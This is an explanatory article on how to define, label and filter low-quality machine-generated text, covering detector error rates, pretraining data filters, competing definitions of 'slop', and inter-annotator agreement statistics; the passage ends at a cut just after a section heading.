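# Defining, measuring and filtering low-quality machine-generated text

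## Low quality and machine origin as two separate things to measure

Machine-generated text is text written by a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. The web now contains a lot of it, though surveys disagree on whether its share is closer to a tenth or a half. Some of it is useful, and the low-quality part is usually called "slop".

Researchers who study the web want to know how much slop it contains, and people who assemble training data for language models want to know whether to remove it. Both groups have to determine whether a text is poor and, separately, whether a machine wrote it. The word "slop" combines the two, which makes it easy to mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of the other.

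### Where the word came from

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). *Oxford Word of the Year* (2024) notes that people were also using it for overly sentimental literature by the mid-nineteenth century.

Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* traces the AI sense of "slop" back to at least 2022, but it caught on in May 2024. A poet and technologist who goes by "deepfates" posted that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, just as "spam" had become the term for unwanted email. The software developer Simon Willison picked up the comparison a day later and, in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), added a limit: "Not all promotional content is spam, and not all AI-generated content is slop." He reserved the word for material that someone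 generates mindlessly and pushes on people who never asked for it. His example was an AI-generated travel guide from Microsoft that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. Later that month, the Guardian's *Spam, junk … slop?* (2024) quoted him hoping that the name would mark publishing unreviewed AI content as bad behaviour, as "spam" had done for unwanted marketing.

Oxford University Press, in *Voting opens for Oxford Word of the Year 2024* (2024), put "slop" on a shortlist of six after its use for language-model output had risen by 332% that year, but "brain rot" won. Merriam-Webster and The Economist both chose "slop" as their word of the year for 2025, as Axios reported in *"Slop" to the top* (2025).

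Meanwhile, the meaning of "slop" broadened in two ways. The American Dialect Society also voted for "slop" as its 2025 word of the year, and the announcement, *"Slop" is the American Dialect Society's 2025 Word of the Year* from the American Name Society, notes that speakers now attach "slop" to other words to describe anything of little value that comes in mass quantities. In that usage, slop need not be machine-made. Scientific American complains about people who apply the word to everything AI produces, including good work. Anyone who wants to count slop therefore has to check separately that a text is low quality and that a machine produced it.

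### Four kinds of text

Here are four invented passages of advice about a dripping tap.

- Human-written and good: "If it only drips when it's off, it's the washer. Take the old one to the shop with you, because there are three sizes and they all look the same."
- Human-written and poor: "Dripping tap? Our dripping tap experts know dripping taps. Read on for our top dripping tap tips for your dripping tap."
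- Machine-generated and good: "Shut off the water under the sink and open the tap to drain it. Unscrew the handle, lift out the valve and replace the rubber washer at its base."
- Machine-generated and poor: "A dripping tap is more than a minor inconvenience. It is a reminder that the small details of a home deserve our care and attention."

A text's origin is a fact about how it was produced, and the text may carry no trace of it. A plumber could have written the instructions about the valve word for word. Judging quality means deciding whether the text does its job, which depends on what the reader wanted. The same instructions would be a poor answer for someone who had asked which tap to buy.

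People have long produced poor writing in bulk. Scientific American describes Grub Street, the part of London where impoverished writers in the early 1700s turned out pamphlets and sensational stories for whoever would pay. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary made the street's name a synonym for "mean production". *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) includes a modern example, a news article by a human journalist in which labellers marked many phrases as signs of slop. One of the 19 experts surveyed for the paper gave excessive marketing copy and rambling, unedited prose as examples of human-written slop.

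The same study also covers the opposite case, machine-generated text that is not slop. The researchers had language models answer a sample of real search queries and asked professional copy-editors whether each answer was slop. The copy-editors said yes for about 27% of them. A perfect test of machine origin would have flagged every answer, so as a test for slop it would have been wrong nearly three times in four. The copy-editors often disagreed with one another, so 27% is a rough figure, but it would have to be far too low for machine origin to be a good proxy for slop in that set.

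Some text comes from both a person and a model. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quoted in May 2026, described bug reports in which a person had noticed a real problem and then had a model reword the account. He said the results were confident, long and usually inaccurate. Such text is AI-edited, meaning that a person wrote it and a model then substantially revised it. Anyone who sorts texts only into "human-written" and "machine-generated" has to decide where AI-edited text goes, and that decision changes the count of machine-generated texts.

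### Why a detector cannot measure quality

A detector is a program that predicts whether a language model wrote a text. In an invented example, someone runs a detector on 100 texts whose origin and quality are already known.

| Kind of text | Number of texts | Flagged as machine-generated | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated, poor | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Machine-generated, good | 20 | 18 | 2 |
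| Human-written, poor | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Human-written, good | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 58 |

Prevalence is the true share of texts that have the property in question. Here 40 of the 100 texts are machine-generated, so the prevalence of machine-generated text is 40%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of machine-generated texts that the detector flags, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated, here 36 out of 42, or 86%.

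Precision depends on the corpus as well as on the detector. Suppose the same program, which flags 90% of machine-generated texts and 10% of human-written ones, is run on a corpus where only 10 texts in 100 are machine-generated. It flags 9 of those 10, but also 9 of the 90 human-written texts, so precision falls to 50%. It flags 18% of the corpus when only 10% is machine-generated, so the share of flagged texts must be corrected before it can serve as an estimate of the share of machine-generated ones.

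The flags in the table can also be used to look for poor writing. Of the 42 flagged texts, 20 are poor, a precision of 48%. There are 40 poor texts in all, so recall is 50%. Deleting every flagged text would remove 22 good texts and leave 20 poor ones. Picking texts at random would give a precision of 40%, so the detector does little better than chance at finding poor writing, although it is quite good at finding machine-generated text.

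Improving the detector would hardly help identify poor texts, because even a perfect one would flag all 40 machine-generated texts, including the 20 that aren't poor, and miss the 20 poor texts that people wrote.

In the table, half of the machine-generated texts and a third of the human-written ones are poor. If instead nearly all machine text were bad and nearly all human text good, origin would be a serviceable stand-in for quality, and on some websites this may be nearly true. But the only way to find out is to judge quality separately, which is the work the stand-in was supposed to save. The answer can also go out of date, because the quality of machine text rises when a new model writes better. And a user can tell a model to avoid the habits that mark its text as machine-generated, which may reduce the number of flags without making the text any more useful. The news articles that Shaib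 and colleagues studied include a set that models wrote under such an instruction.

### Why builders of training data care

The first and longest stage in making a language model is pretraining. Developers take a huge collection of text, the pretraining corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions, but most of what it has learned about language and the world comes from pretraining.

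*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The AI company Reflection used 23.8 trillion for its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Only the web supplies close to this much text, and many developers get it from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has automatically saved web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that developers had trained at least 64% of them on filtered versions of the archive. More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl.

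Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month, and by its count the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Each crawl comes in three forms: the full response from each web server, metadata such as headers and links, and the plain text of the pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed raw responses for that month and 5.84 tebibytes of text (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The August pages came from 40.2 million hosts, and no earlier crawl had visited roughly a third of the addresses. A crawl can therefore add hundreds of millions of new pages, and the crawler saves what each server sends with no reliable record of who or what wrote it.

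Corpus builders can't read all this text, so they rely on quality filters, which are rules and classifiers for choosing which documents to keep. One widely used rule, which dates from DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages with too much repetition, on the grounds that such pages tend to be uninformative. The public dataset DCLM-Baseline was also filtered by removing duplicates and scoring each page for quality with a small classifier. None of these steps tests for machine origin. The repetition rule would probably remove the human-written "dripping tap experts" passage above, but it would keep the machine-generated musing on the details of a home.

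Model builders worry about slop because models learn to imitate the text they are trained on, and because every worthless page uses computing time that could go to a better one. They also fear model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output get worse. But every filter removes some good text along with the bad, and filtering may not be worthwhile for some models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered pool.

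Perplexity, which appears in both quality filters and machine-text detectors, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### The order of the work

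Measuring or removing slop starts with a definition that two people could apply to the same page. People then have to label actual texts with it, because their disagreements show where the definition is too vague. An automatic quality score comes next, since it has to be checked against those labels. Detecting machine origin is a separate task with its own error rates, which are needed to estimate how much of a corpus is machine-generated from the number of flagged texts. Finding out whether training on that material does any harm requires training models with and without it. Filtering comes last, and the test of a filter is whether the model trained on the remaining text is better.

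## Writing a definition that can be applied to a text

Merriam-Webster defines slop as low-quality content that is produced by AI, usually in large quantities. A reader can judge the quality of a single web page with some effort, but the page may not show whether AI produced it or whether its owner published thousands of similar pages, so even a clear definition can be impossible to apply to a particular text.

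Researchers operationalize a vague concept by turning it into a rule or procedure that yields a measurement. For slop, the main choice is whether the person applying the rule must observe faults in the text, how it was produced, or the burden it places on readers. Everyday definitions tend to mix these. Willison's, for example, requires both that the text was produced mindlessly and that its reader didn't ask for it.

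### Faults in the text

In September 2025, Shaib and colleagues published a detailed list of the faults that make a text slop. They first surveyed 19 people: six who worked in natural language processing, five in writing, three in machine learning, two in engineering, two in linguistics and one in philosophy. They asked each person to define slop, in AI-generated or human-written text, and to name its characteristics. Only 11 had encountered the word in connection with AI before, so some answers may describe what a knowledgeable person dislikes in machine text rather than how people use the word.

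The researchers then coded the answers, attaching a short label to each idea. A complaint about rambling prose might be labeled "verbosity". They kept adding codes until the answers produced no new ones, a point called saturation, and ended up with 15. Each author separately reviewed the coding, including any disagreements and overlaps, and the team merged redundant codes, such as vagueness into information density. Eleven codes remained, in three themes: information utility (whether the text gives its reader anything useful), information quality (whether the content is accurate and suitably presented) and style quality (how the text reads).

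| Theme | Code | Experts who raised it | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Relevance | 9 | The text doesn't address the query or task, or adds nothing to it |
| Information utility | Density | 5 | Many words convey little, or the statements would fit almost any context |
| Information quality | Factuality | 7 | Claims are false, fabricated or misleading |
| Information quality | Bias | 2 | Claims are one-sided, or a point of view is missing where the text needs one |
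| Style quality | Repetition | 7 | The same words or points recur without adding information |
| Style quality | Coherence | 6 | Ideas are badly ordered or inconsistent, and hard to follow |
| Style quality | Verbosity | 5 | The wording is longer or more flowery than the content needs |
| Style quality | Fluency | 4 | The wording is unnatural, even if the grammar is correct |
| Style quality | Tone | 3 | The voice is generic, or too formal, casual or confident for the context |
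| Style quality | Templatedness | 2 | The same sentence pattern or layout appears again and again |
| Style quality | Word complexity | 1 | Jargon or rare words don't suit the audience |

Some of these are similar. The labelling guide's example of verbosity is a long, ornate sentence that amounts to "I enjoyed the coffee", which an editor could shorten without losing the point. Its example of low density is a sentence about the fast-paced modern world, which would have almost nothing left if an editor cut the filler. "Bias" is broader than its name suggests, since it includes a film review that gives the star rating and the budget but no opinion of the film.

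Relevance, the most common code, came up in fewer than half of the answers, so the counts don't support making any single fault a requirement. The other ten experts may well have agreed that irrelevance matters, since people leave things out when they answer open questions. Saturation also depends on who answered, and 19 search engineers might have raised other complaints.

Shaib and colleagues defined slop for their labellers as "some combination" of generic, wordy, inaccurate and irrelevant text, without specifying how many faults are enough. Their guide lets labellers mark minor faults in a text and still decide that it isn't slop. In the resulting labels, the faults that best predicted a verdict of slop differed between news articles and answers to search queries.

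Several codes also depend on information outside the text. The guide's example of irrelevance is a reply that lists the health benefits of running to someone who wants to improve their marathon time. The same list would be relevant on a page about why to take up running. When a labeller has no query or task to compare the text with, the guide's test is whether the text is relevant to itself.

### How someone produced it

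In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone will define slop precisely. They offer three features typical of slop, though an example need not have all three. Superficial competence means the output looks skilfully made but lacks substance, craft or communicative intent. Asymmetric effort means it took far less work than it would have without AI. Mass producibility means it belongs to a system for making and distributing content in bulk. An editor can look for missing substance in the text, but effort and bulk are facts about how the text was produced, and intent is a fact about its producer.

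Kommers and colleagues also argue that slop has value. Most highly specific content has too small an audience to justify the cost of a human making it. AI brings that cost close to zero, so it can supply content that someone wants but no human would have made. They add that critics have been wrong about popular culture before. In 1939 the art critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell and the songs of Tin Pan Alley as kitsch, and Rockwell now has his own museum.

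Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that this argument doesn't fit the definition. Its main example is a child who generates a video of their own father dancing in his underwear. The child makes the video for an audience of one and has a definite joke in mind, so it seems to have both intent and a personal purpose. Kommers and colleagues partly answer this by allowing for personalised outputs as long as someone *could* mass-produce them, but almost anything a model makes would meet that condition. Nishal and colleagues also point out that the argument from past mistakes about kitsch would equally support rehabilitating spam, and that nobody has asked the father about the video.

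This dispute affects what researchers can measure. If slop is worthless by definition, they can never find a valuable piece of it. If slop is whatever people make cheaply and in bulk with AI, they can study how much of it is good, but they can no longer use the label to pick out poor text.

Effort is also hard to observe from outside, a practical problem that the literature review *AI Slop: Definitions and Normative Status* raises. In *The unwritten and the unread* (2026), the law professor Matthew Sag describes reading 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables in a year. One struck him as pure slop, and many others had what he took to be signs of AI drafting, but he admits he doesn't know how the authors wrote them. Purpose can be just as hard to observe. *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop* (Mantzarlis, 2025) separates slop by purpose and form, which helps in choosing countermeasures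 but may require knowing what the producer intended.

Occasionally the text itself contains the evidence. In *What's AI Slop?*, Solove (2026) quotes a New York magazine article about the machine-generated stories that overwhelmed the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld. Some still included the prompt, which could be as short as "Write a 1,000-word science-fiction story."

### What it costs the reader

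Furze's *The Effort Economy of Slop* uses a definition from Willison's blog, that slop takes a person more effort to consume than it took to produce. Taken literally, this covers nearly everything that models write, including good answers, because someone can type a question in ten seconds and spend a minute reading the answer.

The workplace term "workslop" is narrower. Willison (2025) quoted a definition of it as AI-generated work that passes for good work but lacks the substance to advance the task, so the person who receives it has to interpret, correct or redo it. The harm is this extra work, which recipients can report. BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in September 2025. According to the legal-technology company HaystackID, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve.

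Two law professors at Boston University have combined effort and cost in a test for policymakers. In a draft dated September 2026, Silbey and Hartzog, in *AI Slop*, provisionally define slop as the output of an automated system that has three properties:

- **Negligible exertion:** little thought, revision or judgment went into it.
- **Asymmetrical imposition:** the recipient has to do the work that the sender skipped, such as filling gaps and correcting errors.
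- **Domain degradation:** output of this kind tends to damage the field it enters, by flooding it, cheapening human effort or introducing errors and bad habits.

Each property comes in degrees, so a text can be more or less sloppy. Silbey and Hartzog don't count AI-generated earthquake alerts as slop. The alerts take negligible effort and leave recipients to deal with any mistakes, but they may improve the field rather than degrade it. This implies that the three scores can't simply be added up, because a text that scores high on low effort and imposition still isn't slop if it scores zero on degradation.

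The three properties don't include low quality. HaystackID observes that a clumsy first draft can pass this test, while a polished report that nobody vouches for fails it.

Imposition can be measured where someone keeps records. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid for reports of security flaws until January 2026. More than 15% of the reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. The security team used to check fewer than seven reports for each real flaw, and in 2025 it had to check more than 20. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, blames AI-generated reports. His figures measure the imposition well, but they don't separate those reports from others that were merely poor.

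Degradation is much harder to apply. Sag suspects that it is circular, because deciding whether a use of AI degrades a field seems to require a prior view of whether that use is good or bad. He also notes that the damage is cumulative. A single manuscript could not show, for example, that *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023, an increase the journal's editors read as a sign of AI use.

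Readers also disagree about what counts as a burden. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the term "AI slop". Complaints about defects in the content appeared in 305 of them and enjoyment in 68, and some people enjoyed the same absurdity that others complained about. Li and Banks made this disagreement part of their definition. The forums were concerned mostly with images and video, so the sample provides little evidence about text, but a padded article could easily divide its readers too. Any measure of the burden on readers therefore has to specify which readers.

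### One product guide in four versions

One hypothetical example is a 900-word web guide to choosing a kettle, in which every statement is true. It opens with 200 words on the place of hot drinks in modern life, explains three times that a bigger kettle holds more water, and in the last paragraph recommends a kettle for a small household. The site's owner had a model write this guide and 4,000 similar ones from manufacturers' specifications, and read none of the guides.

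A copy-editor with the list of codes would mark low density, verbosity and repetition, and nothing under factuality. The list has no threshold, so the copy-editor has to decide whether those marks make the guide slop. The guide plainly took little effort to produce. How much time it wastes depends on the reader. Reading all of it takes nearly four minutes at 240 words a minute, but a buyer who wants only the 60-word recommendation can skip to the end and read it in 15 seconds.

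Small changes to the page pull the definitions apart.

| Version of the guide | Faults in the text? | Low-effort production? | Cost to a hurried buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 true but padded words, generated and never checked | Yes | Yes | Several minutes |
| The same 900 words, which an employee spent a morning writing | Yes | No | Several minutes |
| 150 true and useful words, generated and never checked | No | Yes | Very little |
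| 150 words that give the wrong capacity for the kettle, generated and never checked | Yes, if someone looks up the capacity | Yes | The wrong kettle |

The two long versions are identical, so a reader can't tell from the words alone that only the first is slop in the sense of low-quality *machine-generated* text.

The short, accurate guide is the hardest case to classify. Judged by its text, it is good, but it has two of the features that Kommers and colleagues list, asymmetric effort and mass producibility. If it covers a kettle too obscure for anyone to review, it could also illustrate their argument that slop has value. On Silbey and Hartzog's test, one such page seems harmless, but 4,000 of them might make it hard to find guides by people who had used the kettles. The verdict then depends on whether we judge the page or the whole site.

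### What a crawled page allows

A web crawl supplies each page's address, the server's response and the text, but not the prompt, the drafts or anything about what readers did next. Often there is no named author either.

From the text alone, a labeller can judge repetition, templatedness, verbosity, coherence and fluency, and make a fair attempt at judging density. Checking factuality requires an outside source. Relevance, bias, tone and word complexity depend on the text's purpose and audience. The labeller has to guess these from the title and the rest of the page, which is easy for a kettle guide but harder for a page called "Home".

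The way a text was produced can leave a few traces, such as a forgotten prompt or thousands of similar pages on the same host. Similar pages don't prove that a language model was used, though, because shops and weather services were filling templates from databases long before such models existed. A detector can provide evidence that a machine wrote a text, but it can't measure how much effort a person put into it. One person might spend a day checking a model's draft, find nothing to change and publish the same text that someone else publishes unread.

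A researcher cannot measure the effort a text demands of readers without having people read it. The researcher could imagine a reader with a task and estimate how many of the page's words that reader would need, but this mostly amounts to judging density and relevance.

So and Long (2026), who also co-wrote *Why Slop Matters*, would object to any definition of slop that can be applied to a text. In *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, they now use "SLOP" for a social condition in which people can no longer rely on the usual signs of quality. They argue that the value or harm of a text comes from who makes it, who engages with it and why. If they are right, a crawl can't show how much harm slop does, but it can still show how many pages have particular faults.

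### Choosing a definition for the job

Tests of effort and imposition work best where someone can question the sender. A manager can ask an employee whether they checked a report before sending it, and a journal can ask an author to explain a paragraph. Silbey and Hartzog's test is useful for writing rules for such settings.

When researchers compare models on set writing tasks, they already know that a machine wrote each output, and the effort behind each one is much the same. They also chose the tasks, so they can judge relevance. It therefore makes sense to measure faults relative to the task. *SlopBench* (2026) uses a deliberately narrow version, "surface slop", meaning repeated or inflated patterns that a program can count. It covers 19,928 outputs from 18 models on 112 writing tasks. The scoring compares paragraph rhythm and word patterns with human writing in the same broad medium,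 openings with the model's other attempts at the same task, and length with the task's target. The ranking of the models changes with the kind of writing and the weight given to each measure. A model could also score well on surface slop while getting its facts wrong, so an evaluator who cares about usefulness needs to measure relevance and factuality as well.

A web survey needs a definition that labellers can apply in the same way to millions of unrelated pages, and again a year later. That favours a short list of faults visible in the text, with a fixed threshold and a separate label for machine origin. The share of slop is then the share of pages with both labels:

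share of slop = share machine-generated × share of machine-generated pages that are poor

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pages are machine-generated and 120 of those are poor. Slop makes up 30% × 40%, or 12%, of the sample. If 200 of the 700 human-written pages are also poor, then 32% of all the pages are poor. Multiplying this overall rate by the 30% machine-generated share gives 9.6%, which is too low because machine-generated pages in this sample are poor more often than human-written ones. Researchers therefore have to label the same pages for both origin and quality, rather than combine the machine-generated share from one study with the quality figure from another.

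A training filter is meant to improve the resulting model, so its definition of low quality doesn't depend directly on the site owner's laziness or a shopper's impatience. The padded kettle guide is tiresome, but its statements about kettles are true and it may be worth training on. The short guide reads better, but the model could learn the wrong capacity from it. The definition therefore has to be provisional. The builder starts with a list of suspected faults and keeps a fault on the list if removing pages that have it improves the trained model. Machine origin belongs on that list only if experiments show that machine-generated text does harm beyond its other faults. The builder also has to consider pages together, because millions of near-copies of a padded guide would waste a lot of training time, even though a single one hardly matters in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

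## Having people label texts and checking whether they agree

Shaib and colleagues wanted to know whether different people would apply their list of faults the same way, so they hired five professional copy-editors through the freelancing site Upwork, at $35 to $45 an hour, and compared the editors' labels.

### How the copy-editors worked

In a pilot round, all five annotators labelled the same 10 news articles and 10 answers to search queries. An article averaged 871 words and took 10 to 15 minutes to label, while an answer averaged 55 words and took four to seven minutes.

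The copy-editors read each text in full and judged whether it was slop or not. They then highlighted spans (stretches of words within the text) and gave each span one or more codes from the guide. Judging first reduces the risk that searching for faults will persuade someone that a decent article is bad. But it also makes the verdict a first impression, which the copy-editors didn't have to base on the faults they marked afterwards.

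After the pilot, the copy-editors met to compare their labels. They disagreed mostly about terms and working habits rather than about which passages were faulty. For example, they had to decide whether to label every fault or only the most serious ones, and whether "fluency" meant correct grammar or natural wording.

The researchers then kept three of the five, based on the quality of their labels and their availability. All three were native English speakers from North America with at least 15 years of experience, so they had more in common than three readers chosen at random would. Each labelled 71 articles and 41 answers. The agreement figures come from the 45 articles and 10 answers that all three labelled.

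### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts that two people label the same way. In an invented example, labellers A and B read the same 100 texts.

| | B says slop | B says not slop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says slop | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A says not slop | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 75 texts, so raw agreement is 0.80. But both call most texts "not slop", so they would agree on most texts even if they assigned their labels at random.

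Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both people would say "slop" plus the probability that both would say "not slop", if each labeled at random at their own overall rates. Here it is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

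Many researchers dislike the fact that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as the kappa paradox. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two possible labels, that estimate is

chance agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the average share of texts that the two labellers call slop. In the example, q is 0.15, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.255. AC1 is (0.80 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255), or about 0.73.

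The gap between 0.22 and 0.73 comes entirely from how the two measures estimate chance agreement. Kappa is calculated as if both people guessed on every text. Gwet assumed that people guess only on some texts, and he took lopsided labels as a sign that they guess less. His estimate of chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as slop gets rarer, while kappa's grows.

AC1 can be high even when one person gives every item the same label. In data from *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, but one of the three had put all 57 trials under "individual", so the data contain no evidence that this person could tell the two kinds apart. This is a reason to doubt the paper's suggestion that it might always be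 appropriate to use AC1.

In the invented example, when one labeller calls a text slop, the other agrees 5 times out of 15 (33%), compared with 75 times out of 85 (88%) when one labeller says a text is not slop. Kappa is low mainly because of the 33%, and AC1 is high mainly because of the 88%. The 33% matters to someone who plans to delete slop, and the easiest solution is to report both percentages along with the coefficients.

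Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the bands as slight agreement up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch admitted that the bands were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the bands also don't carry over to AC1, because the same labels can produce very different values of the two coefficients.

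### Agreement on the overall verdict

The three copy-editors agreed poorly on which texts were slop. The table gives kappa and AC1 from Shaib and colleagues, first for all the shared texts and then for the news articles alone. The raw agreement is estimated from these two coefficients, assuming that both copy-editors in a pair said "slop" equally often. If they didn't, the raw agreement would be somewhat lower.

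| Copy-editors | Kappa, all | AC1, all | Raw agreement, all (estimate) | Kappa, news | AC1, news | Raw agreement, news (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 49% | −0.15 | 0.12 | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 58% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 68% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 55% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 59% |

The samples are so small that, by a rough calculation, each kappa has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.3, which is too wide to rank the pairs with any confidence. Shrinking the margin to ±0.1 would take about 450 shared texts. If these were all news articles, each copy-editor would need about 94 hours, at a cost of roughly $3,750.

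Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks poor here because slop is uncommon, but the copy-editors called 36% of the texts slop on average, which is too common for that explanation to work. If two people each call 36% of texts slop and agree on 80% of them, their kappa is 0.57, compared with 0.60 if each had called half the texts slop. Kappa falls to 0.22 only when the rate is much more lopsided, like the 15% in the invented example. Zec and colleagues found that the paradox becomes noticeable once the more common label covers more than about 60% of cases, and "not slop" covers 64% here, only slightly above that threshold.

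The paradox also requires high raw agreement, which was absent here. Two people who each called 36% of texts slop at random would agree on about 54% of all the texts. Copy-editors 1 and 2 seem to have agreed on only about 49%, so a different correction for chance couldn't show good agreement.

The researchers' other explanation is more convincing. They hadn't expected strong agreement, because they regard the overall verdict as partly subjective.

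Labellers may also disagree because some are stricter than others. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), for example, three experienced labellers had an AC1 of 0.62 on whether a text expressed stigma. In the next round, which included a new labeller, AC1 fell to 0.22. The new labeller saw stigma in 67% of the texts, while the two returning labellers saw it in 30% and 25%. Anyone can check for this by comparing how often each labeller says yes.

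The copy-editors probably don't fit this pattern. The coefficients in the table are consistent with all three labeling texts as "slop" at fairly similar rates, close to the reported average of 36%. If so, they mostly disagreed about *which* texts were slop, and asking one of them to be more lenient wouldn't have raised their agreement much.

### Agreement on spans and codes

The copy-editors agreed more on where the faults were. Shaib and colleagues calculated how much each pair's highlights overlapped. The overlap was 0.80 for copy-editors 1 and 2, 0.64 for 1 and 3, and 0.67 for 2 and 3. Copy-editors 1 and 2 had the most overlap but agreed least on the verdict, so two editors can apparently object to the same paragraphs and still disagree about whether the article as a whole is slop.

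These overlaps are not corrected for chance, though. If one person highlights 60% of an article, about 60% of what anyone else highlights will fall inside those spans by luck. The gap between an overlap of 0.80 and a kappa of −0.12 therefore doesn't show how much more reliable spans are than verdicts.

All three did agree on some passages. They marked as irrelevant two sentences about the surgical treatment of Roman gladiators and what Renaissance surgeons did later. They also all flagged a remark about climate change that an article had attributed to a real Princeton scientist but that could not be traced to that scientist.

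For the analysis, the researchers merged the 11 codes into seven. "Structure" covers repetition and templatedness, and "tone" also covers fluency, verbosity and word complexity. The next table shows how well the three annotators agreed on whether each code applied anywhere in a text.

| Code | Kappa, news | AC1, news | AC1, all shared texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
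| Structure | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Tone | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Shaib and colleagues treat an AC1 above 0.5 as dependable, which would make factuality the best code. The figures for separate pairs of copy-editors are less encouraging. Counts reconstructed from them fit a set of 44 articles. Copy-editors 1 and 2 both marked a factual error in four articles, and only one of them did in another four. Copy-editors 1 and 3 both marked one in a single article, and only one of them did in another ten. The AC1 for the second pair is still 0.70 because neither marked a factual error in the other 33 articles, even though their lists of articles with factual errors would have only one article in common.

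Density has a similar problem. Copy-editor 3 marked it in about half of the articles, but the other two together marked it in only four. Copy-editors 1 and 2 therefore have an AC1 of 0.92 for density, although they seem to have marked it in the same article only once.

The guide may be part of the problem, because it told labellers to code the most significant issues rather than everything they could find. A missing code therefore doesn't mean the labeller looked for the fault and found none.

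The figures for structure need extra caution. According to the paper's tables, structural faults appear in 52% of the shared news articles (about 24) and in 75% of all 55 shared texts (about 41). That leaves about 17 faulty texts among only ten answers, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or must use a different grouping of codes. The figures for tone have the same problem.

Since a text can have several codes, the researchers also needed a measure that gives credit for partly matching sets. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a choice that follows Marchal, Scholman and colleagues' *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-label Annotations* (2022). Alpha works with disagreement instead of agreement:

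alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

MASI distance measures the disagreement between two sets of codes. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no codes. In between, it depends on how many codes they share, and it is smaller if one set contains the other than if each has a code the other lacks. For example, the distance between "density and relevance" and "density" alone is about 0.67, while the distance between "density and relevance" and "density and bias" is about 0.89.

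Across all the shared texts, alpha was 0.44 for the codes about information quality and 0.37 for each of the other two themes. An alpha of 0.44 means the average distance was 44% smaller than expected by chance. So the copy-editors often chose overlapping codes but rarely the same full set.

Even one person may not label consistently. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) compares the labels an expert gave the same text in different sessions. The expert divided the text into segments and labeled the function of each one. The boundaries stayed the same from one session to the next, but the labels changed. Some of the disagreement between the copy-editors may come from the same kind of inconsistency. To find out how much, a researcher can mix a few already labeled texts in with others some weeks later and check whether each person labels them the same way again.

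### Which faults went with a verdict of slop

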